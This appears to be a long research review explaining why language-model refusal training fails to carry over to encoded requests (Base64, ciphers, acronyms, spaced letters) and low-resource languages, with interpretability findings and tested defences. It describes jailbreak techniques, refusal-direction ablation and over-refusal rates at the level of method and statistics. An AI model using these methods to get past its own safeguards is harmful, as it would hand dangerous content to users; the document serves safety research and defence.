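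A filter can reach parity with the main model without being as large. A few lines of code can decode Base64 more reliably than any language model, so a small filter with a decoder may be enough for standard formats. Parity is harder to reach when a user invents a cipher and explains it in the prompt. A fixed decoder won't have that rule, so the filter has to understand the explanation about as well as the main model does.

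Claude v1.3 shows the limits of training against specific attacks. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. They tested four role-play prompts from a public website. Three got no harmful answers, and the fourth got them for 3 of 32 requests. Two of the four also made the model refuse the harmless question about the unicorn. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods worked. The training seems to have made the model resist role-play attacks and refuse some harmless requests, without teaching it to recognize disguised harm in general.

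Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might be able to follow ROT13 instructions reliably. In one example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the earlier reasoning model o1 received almost the same ROT13 instructions that they had used. It decoded the request in its hidden reasoning, compared it with OpenAI's policies and refused. The example shows that better decoding can help a model refuse when training teaches the model to use it that way. It does not contradict Wei and colleagues' claim about scale, because OpenAI had also changed the safety training to teach the model the policies and how to reason about them.

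### Where the training data is known

Wei and colleagues describe their evidence for mismatched generalization as indirect because they could not see the safety data. OpenAI or Anthropic may have included some encoded requests in it, which would explain why refusal carried over as well as it did when the models could reply in English. Or the data may have contained none, and the models may have generalized from ordinary refusals. The models' behaviour alone does not show which explanation is correct.

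In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building a small artificial language and controlling all of the training data. Their models had about three million parameters. Each prompt contained a string of 15 to 25 symbols and two task symbols from a set of 12. Each task symbol was an instruction to replace every symbol in the string according to a fixed table, like a simple cipher. The researchers defined certain pairings of tasks and strings as unsafe and used safety training to teach the models to respond to these with a null symbol, the equivalent of a refusal.

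Two of the 12 task symbols were held out of safety training to test whether the models would also refuse prompts that used them. Each stood for exactly the same replacement table as a symbol that did appear, so a prompt with a held-out symbol meant the same thing as one that safety training covered. The models could carry out these prompts because they had learned all 12 symbols in earlier training.

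They almost never did. The table shows how accurately the models followed unsafe instructions after three kinds of safety training, each run at the larger of two learning rates. Supervised training gives the model examples of good responses, preference tuning adds worse responses to avoid, and unlearning directly lowers the probability of unwanted responses.

| Safety training | Only covered task symbols | One held-out task symbol |
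|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 51.6% | 100% |
| Preference tuning | 11.8% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 98.5% |

Jain and colleagues scored refusals separately and found that every model produced the null symbol for at least 99.6% of ordinary unsafe prompts. The two scores can add up to more than 100%, so the difference between the columns is more informative than any one figure. That difference is large for preference tuning and unlearning but less clear for supervised training, where the models already scored above 50% without a held-out symbol. The smaller learning rate gave the same pattern, with scores of 92% to 100% for held-out symbols.

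This is the best direct evidence that a gap in safety training can by itself cause the failure that Wei and colleagues described. Jain and colleagues know which symbols were missing from the safety training data, and that these had the same function as symbols in the data. Prompts that mixed a safe task with an unsafe one, their version of competing objectives, also raised compliance in the same models. They also found that successful attacks produced internal activity similar to that produced by safe prompts.

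The toy models are a hard test of whether refusal carries over, though. Only the shared replacement table connects a held-out symbol to its twin, and the models had only ten other task symbols to learn a general safety rule from. A large language model has seen explanations of Base64, examples with their decodings, and harmful subjects in many forms, so it has more ways to connect an encoded request to its plaintext. It can also write out the plaintext if the prompt lets it.

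A similar failure occurs with ordinary words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports on image-generating models given safety training to refuse to draw feet. The models refused most prompts containing the word "feet", but only one ever refused when the prompt used the rare expression "secondary balance units" instead. Refusal rates differed even between repeated training runs of the same kind. Developers cannot test for a rare expression or an encoding that they have not thought of.

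Refusal training can fail to carry over even when the request is in plain words. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that current frontier models do not always apply the refusals they learned in text when they control a robot, and it gives the same explanation. Each task had only one wording and the groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The models may also have refused more often because they recognized that they were being tested, in which case the problem would be worse in practice.

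However, narrow training can have broader effects on behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that rewarding beneficial behaviour in one domain improved behaviour well outside it. They did not study encodings, but their result makes it unsafe to assume that a model will answer harmful requests in Base64 just because its training set contained no Base64. Researchers could test this more directly on an open model such as Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They could remove any encoded requests from the safety data, retrain the model, and compare it with a version trained with some included.

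### Refusing the request and withholding the output

A harmless request can produce harmful text. For example, someone might ask a model to decode a message without knowing that it contains instructions for a crime. The request itself gives no reason to refuse, so the model has to judge the decoded text. Maskey and colleagues therefore distinguish between refusing a harmful instruction and withholding a harmful output.

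They tested each separately by asking five models from 2024 to decode text. For each of nine ciphers and encodings, they used 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 openings of harmful responses. The models only had to decode these, not act on them. If a model decoded harmless text well and harmful text badly, the researchers took the difference as a sign of safety training:

drop for instructions = accuracy on harmless texts − accuracy on harmful instructions

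drop for outputs = accuracy on harmless texts − accuracy on harmful responses

They count the first as over-refusal, because decoding a request does not carry it out, and the second as desirable. The figures below are the shares of texts that the models decoded exactly, averaged over three methods that some models could read and Bacon's cipher, which all of them almost always failed to decode.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful responses |
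|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decoding performance dropped the most on harmful texts, while GPT-4o decoded harmful responses almost as well as harmless texts. The other two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, decoded too little for a comparison. Maskey and colleagues conclude that safety training favours one kind of protection over the other, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop was larger for harmful instructions and GPT-4o mini's was larger for harmful responses. But GPT-4o mini's two drops differ by only 0.01, which is too little to support that conclusion for this model.

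The drops also mix refusals with ordinary mistakes. On the Caesar cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exact matches fell from 0.99 for harmless texts to 0.64 for harmful instructions, and its score for overlapping runs of words fell equally, from 1.00 to 0.65. A model that refused about a third of the texts would produce this pattern. On Atbash, exact matches fell from 0.90 to 0.58 but the overlap score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so most of the failures must have been nearly correct decodings. Maskey and colleagues interpret such cases as safety training suppressing exact copies of harmful text. But the harmful texts may have been harder to decode, since they came from a different source and models decode likely sentences more accurately.

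The tests of defences on GPT-4o give clearer evidence, because they compare results on the same texts. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. When Llama Guard checked only the encoded input, GPT-4o still decoded 41% of the harmful instructions exactly, compared with 42% without a filter. When Llama Guard also checked the reply, that share fell to 5%, and the share of harmful responses decoded exactly fell from 47% to 12%. Harmless texts were almost unaffected. Asking GPT-4o to judge its own output worked about as well, reducing the shares to 6% for harmful instructions and 2% for harmful responses.

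The same filter was nearly useless on encoded text but effective once the text was decoded, as the argument for safety-capability parity would lead us to expect. A cruder filter, which blocks text to which a small language model assigns low probability, reduced the rate of exact decodings of harmless Caesar messages from 90% to 10%, but let both harmful and harmless Morse code messages through.

Checking the output also has drawbacks. Both successful methods blocked most of the harmful instructions that GPT-4o had only decoded, including ones that a security analyst might have good reason to read. The replies they checked were in plain English. If the user asks for an encoded reply, as Wei and colleagues did, a filter that cannot decode the text has no plaintext to check in either the request or the reply.

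## Translation and the uneven safety of languages

Translating a request can get it past refusal training just as encoding it can, but developers have fewer ways to respond. A company could refuse every request in Base64 and inconvenience mostly programmers, but refusing every request in Bengali would shut out a language with about 285 million native speakers. Most people who write in Bengali may receive unsafe answers even though they aren't trying to get around a safeguard. Translation is also harder to undo than Base64, because a filter must be able to process the language of the request.

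The weakness is greatest in low-resource languages, meaning those with little text available for training. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of the archive and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. Bengali has many speakers but counts as low-resource because so little of the archive is in Bengali.

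### The 2023 studies

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) report the best-known figures in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English instructions into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4, translated the replies back and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 answered 1% of the English originals, 53% of the Zulu versions and 43% of the Scots Gaelic versions. In the eight languages with more training text, the rate ranged from 0.6% for Italian to 13% for Bengali.

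The paper's headline figure of 79% counts an instruction as answered if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of four low-resource languages. The figure is high partly because this allows four attempts. If success in each language were independent, the four separate rates would combine to give 84%. Hmong and Guarani had lower rates than the other two languages because about two thirds of the replies were unclear. GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request, and it sometimes mistook a computer script for a theatre script.

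The same version of GPT-4 refused 99.6% of these instructions in Base64. Wei and colleagues had found that Base64 worked much better against an earlier version, although they used different requests. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against known attacks like this one. Any such protection evidently did little to block instructions in Zulu.

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages to create the MultiJail test set. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1% of the requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones, which were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. These rates are far below those for Zulu and Scots Gaelic. But for Bengali, the only language that was hard for GPT-4 in both studies, the rates were almost identical, at 12.7% and 13.3%. The choice of languages therefore probably explains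 much of the difference.

Bad translations do not seem to be the main cause of the unsafe answers. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of the human translations and 11.2% of the machine translations. Adding a popular English role-play jailbreak raised the rate to 81%. Translating the jailbreak as well lowered it to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages, probably because the model understood the jailbreak less well in those languages.

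### How much of the gap remains

In recent models, the size of the gap depends heavily on the developer. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models in up to 60 languages. They replaced the harmful terms in 200 English requests with placeholders, translated these templates, and filled the placeholders with harmful terms in the new language. They also filled them with innocent terms to make harmless requests with nearly the same wording. The table shows six of the models.

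| Model | Harmful requests answered, original English | Harmful requests answered, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Qwen3.5 has almost no safety gap between languages and refuses few harmless requests. GPT-OSS is about as safe but refuses nearly a third of harmless requests. Olmo 3.1 answered none of the English originals but became less safe in nearly every other language. An English-only test would have rated it as highly as GPT-OSS. The English and translated columns are not exactly comparable because the translated requests also contain new terms. Gemma's results reversed on a second set of 500 requests, where it answered 0.8% in English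 and 3.2% after translation.

Commercial models also differ in which language is least safe. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, with ten replies to each prompt. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as the older studies would predict. But 22 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok and all 4 DeepSeek configurations. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of replies were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

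Only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed a failure to understand, so poor comprehension does not explain its result. The count of 22 exaggerates how widespread the reversal is, because many configurations are the same model with different randomness settings. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on it. The models, which include GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are smaller or older than today's strongest ones. Some developers have closed the gap on this test, but the results can't show how the newest models handle languages outside it.

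Those omissions matter because MultiJail has only three low-resource languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. It also reports that developers rarely do safety training outside English, and that when they do, they use a handful of high-resource languages.

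### Shared concepts and a shared refusal direction

Models use many of the same internal features (patterns of activity that represent concepts) across languages, so one might expect refusal to carry over from one language to another. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how the model names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used shared features for smallness and for opposites, along with others that set the language of the answer. The shared features were more directly connected to English words, which made English a partial default.

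Refusal also has a shared component. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and recorded the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces. They then calculated a refusal direction:

r = average activation for harmful prompts − average activation for harmless prompts

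If r is scaled to length 1, replacing each activation x with x − (r · x)r removes the part of x that lies along r. The researchers calculated r from English prompts and removed it while the models answered prompts in other languages. The models then answered far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also raised the share of harmful requests answered, to around 90% or more in most languages. Adding the direction lowered the share. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B answered almost no harmful requests in most languages, and its rate in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%.

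So the models used the same mechanism to refuse in different languages, but requests in some languages did not activate it strongly enough. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a blurrier boundary between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured the boundary with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tight, well-separated clusters. But the score does not predict the failures well. In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50 and German scored lower than Yoruba (0.22 against 0.32), yet the model answered only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German and 83% of those in Yoruba.

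Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, offer a better explanation. They tested three older models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. Average refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, where the models refused 9.8% of harmless requests. The researchers then scored each prompt by how far its activation lay along a harmfulness direction calculated from ten high-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even in languages where the models seldom refused.

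But harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that English prompts score about 10 if harmful and 2 if harmless, and that the model refuses above 6. If Swahili prompts score about 5 and 1, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the harmful ones don't reach the threshold. Adding more of the harmfulness direction restored many of the missing refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it, as this explanation predicts. The model still answered some harmful prompts, so a low score cannot be the whole cause.

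A study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili gives a bleaker picture. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, calculated how much of the English refusal direction reappears in each language:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language that Oppong and colleagues tabulate. It reached 27% for Swahili in Llama and was negative in half of the combinations, which would put harmful prompts slightly towards the harmless side. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that harmful prompts usually score higher, since both studies included Amharic and Swahili. But Oppong and colleagues tabulate the same layer for every model, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most. Oppong and colleagues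 also did not generate replies, so their figures do not show whether a weak signal led to an answer. Experiments in which changing activations restored refusals provide stronger evidence.

The shared mechanism has limits. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the earlier experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model answered 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English direction reduced these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik had little effect even in their own languages. This is unsurprising, because a model that rarely refuses in a language provides few examples of refusal from which to calculate a direction.

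Mismatched generalization therefore seems to be a matter of degree here. In a language the model knows fairly well, a harmful request may activate the same refusal mechanism as in English, but too weakly to produce a refusal. In a language it barely knows, the signal may be too faint or noisy to use. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan et al., 2024) likewise traces the bottleneck to pretraining, where models see little text in these languages.

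### Safety training in more languages

The most direct remedy is to include other languages in safety training, and even a few examples can help. Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate 50 English training examples, 15 of them about unsafe requests, and translate them into nine languages. After fine-tuning on all 500 examples, the model's average rate of unsafe answers outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. With the role-play jailbreak added, the rate was still 60% after fine-tuning, down from 81%. In further tests, a larger share of safety examples made the model safer but less accurate on ordinary language tasks.

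Neuwinger and colleagues had far more data, over a million prompts in 44 languages. They trained several models on example responses and then used preference tuning. The table gives scores before and after both stages. The first two measures use multilingual requests, and the last uses a school mathematics test.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
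|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data, which is encouraging because nobody can collect examples in every language. But Olmo also refused many more harmless requests after training, and all three models became worse at mathematics. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data they mixed in may be partly responsible. The safety gains may also be smaller on other kinds of request, since the same template method produced both the training and the test prompts. On a separate multilingual toxicity test, Apertus and Llama did slightly worse after training.

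Developers of reasoning models also have to decide whether to translate the written reasoning in the training examples. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a small project from January 2026, Al Sahili fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language. Its average safety score across English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi was 0.374 before training and 0.660 after training on English examples. The score was 0.805 when only the prompts were translated and 0.826 when the reasoning was translated too.

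Translating the prompts accounts for most of the gain over English-only training, and part of that gain may come from having more examples. Al Sahili, however, emphasizes the benefit of translating the reasoning. The project did not report refusals of harmless requests, so the model that scored safest could also have been the most likely to refuse everything.

Developers can also adjust a model's activations while it runs. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages, then set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. The system added the harmfulness direction when the classifier detected a harmful prompt and removed it otherwise. In low-resource languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. With AdaSteer, an existing method, the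 gap was only 6.8 points because it also refused so many harmless requests. The classifier needs far less data than retraining, but only someone who can run the model and change its activations can use it.

### Translating into English before checking

Another option is to translate a request into English and have a filter check the translation. The system would also need to translate and check the reply, since the user may ask for an answer in a third language. This would use the stronger safety training in English without changing the main model, but it makes every conversation slower and more expensive, and the quality of the translation limits the filter's accuracy.

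This defence has been tested directly less often than multilingual training, but researchers routinely use the same steps to grade replies. Deng and colleagues translated replies into English and had both people and GPT-4 judge them. The two sets of judgments agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers found that judging safety did not require very good translation. This supports checking translated replies, which often contain several sentences of evidence. A short request contains less evidence for a filter to use, and an attacker can choose wording that translates badly.

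To see how much translation affects safety results, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates several causes of an unsafe reply:

P(safe reply) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability. θ is the language model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the English prompt, γ is the added difficulty of the language, and τ is the remaining difficulty of that prompt in that language. α sets how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If α is 1 and safety exceeds difficulty by 2, the chance of a safe reply is 88%. If τ then rises by 2, the chance falls to 50%.

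Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so most of the prompt-specific differences have other causes. But some of the most extreme values came from prompts that native speakers confirmed were severely mistranslated. A filter that usually gets good translations could still fail badly on a few requests. It could also block harmless ones. For example, the French phrase *poser un lapin* means to stand someone up, but a clumsy translation might be "put down a rabbit", which in English can mean to kill it.

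Even an accurate translation can lose what makes a request harmful. A filter trained mainly on American examples may not recognize the name of a local extremist group. Neuwinger and colleagues tested this by replacing generic terms in their translated prompts with local people, groups and events. Most models answered fewer of the localized requests, perhaps because real names made the harm more obvious. But when the researchers changed only those terms, the two versions succeeded about equally often, and fewer than half of the requests that worked in either version worked in both. A test that uses only translated English requests would therefore miss many failures.

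Checking for such failures takes people who know the language and the place. The Frontier Model Forum describes joint testing, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which automated judges differed noticeably from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. People also disagree about what is harmless. Safety experts reviewing prompts for Neuwinger and colleagues accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the apparent over-refusal may have been reasonable caution.

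Speakers of less common languages can be harmed by too little protection or too much. If a developer adds none, these speakers have weaker safeguards than English speakers. If a developer sets a filter to block anything it can't confidently translate, their ordinary questions will be refused more often. Zhang and colleagues also found that models' replies in low-resource languages were less consistent, so a user may be refused once and then get an answer to the same question on the next attempt.

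## What happens inside a model that decodes a request

In low-resource languages, models often represent a request as harmful, but too weakly to refuse it. If a request is encoded, the model may not have represented its meaning at all when it begins to reply, even if it goes on to decode the request correctly. A person who works out a hidden word normally knows what it means, but a language model can spell out the word without first representing its meaning.

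*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The prompt contained a phrase whose initials spelled the name of a weapon. It told the model to put the initials together and explain how to make the weapon, without reasoning in writing first. The model wrote the weapon's name and a sentence about making it, then refused to give details. When asked the same thing in plain words, it refused immediately.

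### Features and attribution graphs

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. An MLP consists of many neurons, each of which outputs a number, but a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. To get units that are easier to interpret, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLPs that has 30 million of them, called features. Most features are inactive on any given text, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or the start of a new sentence. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading passages that activate it.

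An attribution graph is a map of how the active features lead to one particular output token. Each arrow measures how much one feature contributes to a later one:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

The sum of the incoming contributions determines whether a feature becomes active. A complete graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers remove the less important parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, that this typically cuts the number of nodes (the items the arrows connect) by a factor of ten but reduces the behaviour the graph explains by only 20%.

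The graphs have two important gaps. First, the substitute does not reproduce the original MLPs exactly, and the differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Second, the method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so a graph can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing features in that model and checking whether the output changes as the graph implies.

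### Spelling a word without representing it

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with a harmless acronym. They prompted an 18-layer model with the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" promote outputs with D in first place, features for "Analytics" promote A in second place, and features for "Group" promote G in third. The three paths run in parallel and meet in features that promote the whole token "DAG", but each word also affects the output directly.

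Direct effects like these could produce the right answer by themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each path adds 3 to the score of every three-letter token with the right letter in the right place. "Dag" then scores 9, while "dog" and "dig" score 6. Models convert scores to probabilities by taking exponentials, so "dag" is about 20 (e³) times as likely as "dog" or "dig". Nothing in this calculation represents the whole word or its meaning.

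Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have spelled the weapon's name in much the same way. Lindsey and colleagues found a separate path for each initial, and no point where the model combined the letters into a concept before writing them. The features for the last letter did not help promote the correct spelling. The model's errors fit this account, since it almost always got the first three letters right but misspelled the end about 10% of the time. A model that had already identified the word would probably make this mistake less often.

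On this account, the model could not have refused because of the word's meaning until it had written the word and could process it like any other word in its input. Lindsey and colleagues looked for a joined concept and did not find one, but this evidence is limited because an error node could contain a representation that their features missed.

### The topic without the request

The model still did not refuse after writing the weapon's name in its reply. To see why, Lindsey and colleagues compared this case with the plain request. In the plain request, the weapon's name activates features for that weapon, which combine with the word "make" to activate features for making it. These activate features for dangerous requests and then features for refusing, which promote "I", the usual first word of Claude's refusals.

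Many refusals depend on a combination of this kind. For example, Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using them together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas.

More generally, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers, which are active mostly on ordinary documents, feed into broader features for harmful requests, which are active mostly in conversations. When they trained features only on pretraining text, very few were related to refusal. They suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects these to a general feature for harmful requests. This would help explain mismatched generalization, because if encoded text does not activate the feature for a particular danger, the general feature receives no input from that feature.

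In the first-letters case, the words just after the weapon's name came mainly from copying and grammar, and Lindsey and colleagues found no strong path towards refusal. They then looked for active features related to harm or refusal at the written name and found two plausible candidates. One was about 30% as active as it was under the plain request, and the other about 10%.

Their explanation is that the model had identified the topic, but attention had not connected it to the request for instructions, which was at a different position. The model then restated the request in its own words, which put the weapon and the act of making it side by side. The features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their level under the plain request.

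To test this, the researchers switched on one of the features for making the weapon when the model had written only the weapon's name, at ten times the strength the feature reached later in the reply. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. They also tried features for the weapon in general at a range of strengths, but these raised the probability of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to at most 6%.

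The first result came from setting the feature to ten times its natural level, so it does not show that a normal level would have been enough. The comparison with the topic features is more persuasive, because the researchers also varied the strength of those features and never made refusal the most likely outcome. This supports the view that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused this request because of the combination of weapon and action, and that the topic alone had little effect.

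### Refusal at the next sentence

After the model had restated the request, its features for harmful requests were active, but it was in the middle of a sentence and had only about a 5% probability of switching to a refusal. A little later, about 30% of possible continuations still turned into a refusal to give specifics. Once the model had begun a list, it was very likely to finish the sentence or clause.

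The refusal came at the start of the next sentence, where features that respond to sentence breaks combined with the features for harmful requests to promote "However". When the researchers switched off the sentence-break features and held attention fixed, the model mostly began its refusal with "I" instead. When they also let attention change, the model kept answering. The start of a sentence therefore seems to matter mainly through its effect on attention, which the graph does not explain.

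Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that features keeping text grammatical and coherent push the model to finish a sentence even when other features favour refusal. The summary says the model recognises the danger well before it refuses, but in the full analysis only the rest of one sentence separates the two.

The half-written sentence has much the same effect as the required opening phrases in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The first-letters case therefore starts with the model failing to represent the request and then becomes partly a case of competing objectives, even though the prompt did not specify how the reply should open.

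### The same word with its letters spaced out

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), published a month later, Chen and Lindsey report that the model seemed more inclined to refuse when they wrote the weapon's name as capital letters separated by spaces than when they made the request plainly. They had expected this mild disguise to bring the model a little closer to answering. The model even refused to explain how to detect the weapon, a safety question it answered when asked in plain words. The table summarizes the replies in the two publications.

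| How the weapon's name appeared | Asked how to make it | Asked how to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | Refused | Answered |
| Letters with spaces between them | Refused | Refused |
| Initials of a phrase | Partly answered, then refused | Answered |

In the graph for the spaced letters, the model joined the letters into a concept, which activated features for the weapon, then features for harmful requests, and led to a refusal. But Chen and Lindsey found no features specifically for making the weapon, and the word "make" had little influence, so they replaced it with "detect". The model still refused, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating the weapon.

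They traced the word "creating" to two sources, the weapon's name and the refusal already under way. When they strongly suppressed the features for refusing, the model correctly described the subject as detection. Starting a sentence as a refusal can therefore lead the model to describe the request falsely, and starting one as an answer can lead it to continue past the point where it should have stopped.

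The result complicates the earlier explanation, in which the topic alone was not enough to cause a refusal. One feature for the weapon promoted several of the features for harmful requests. But that feature was even more active on the plain question about detection, which the model answered, so it cannot be the whole cause. When Chen and Lindsey tried to trace the features for harmful requests back further, they mostly reached error nodes.

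The researchers speculate that the spaced letters resemble jailbreaks the model saw in safety training. They looked for direct evidence, such as a feature for disguised text, and found none. If they are right, the training taught the model to react to a prompt's format as well as its meaning. Claude v1.3 may have had a similar problem when it refused a harmless question about a unicorn because the prompt involved role play.

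Research on other models suggests why spaced letters are easier to join than initials. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes how models routinely combine the pieces of a split word in their early layers and represent the whole word at the position of its last piece. This process can also work on single characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tested three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that all three recovered many of the original words in their internal activations. The measure may overstate this somewhat, because it could count a word detected at the wrong place in the text. Spaced letters are close together and have little meaning of their own, so the same process may join them. The initials of a phrase are spread across several words, which the model also has to process as words.

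### How far the case studies reach

The argument depends on distinguishing features for a topic from features for an action, which is hard. Chen and Lindsey describe a feature whose published examples all seemed to concern making the weapon. On a wider range of text, it activated more strongly on a username containing the weapon's name than on a request for instructions. They had labelled it correctly only because they also had a more varied set of examples. Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole update as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

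The evidence also comes from a handful of prompts on one small model that is now two years old. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose successful cases to publish. Even in those, they estimate they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can combine more facts without writing out intermediate steps, so they might also join letters that Claude 3.5 Haiku kept apart.

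Anthropic has since filled part of the gap concerning attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the score that determines how much one position attends to another. Apart from some correction terms, the score is a sum over pairs of features, with one feature from each position:

attention score = Σ (activation of feature i) × (activation of feature j) × (strength of their interaction)

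For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the method shows which features direct the model's attention back to "Sally". It might also show why Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to connect the weapon's name with the request for instructions. The published examples cover repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and checking simple statements, but not the first-letters case.

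### Ciphers and the timing of refusal

More recent studies of ciphers also find that a model may process the harmful meaning too late. Attention layers contain many heads, each moving different information. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the heads that turn the detection of a sensitive subject into a refusal. In three small open models, he found a middle-layer head, which he calls a gate, that helps start this process, and later heads that strengthen the signal.

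Frank then taught the models a substitution cipher through examples in the prompt. He measured detection along a direction in the activations, much as other researchers measure refusal. Encoding harmful requests reduced the detection signal by 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, which he tested on politically censored topics, encoding reduced it by 66%. The models mostly decoded the text or treated it as a puzzle, so they did not necessarily give harmful answers when they failed to refuse.

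In Phi-4-mini, encoded harmful prompts looked like harmless ones at the gate in layer 13. The signal then rose above the harmless level in layers 24 to 29, too late to affect the gate. Frank cautions that this late signal may not represent the decoded meaning and could be a by-product of working on a cipher. If it does represent the meaning, that would help explain why writing out the plaintext first can restore refusals.

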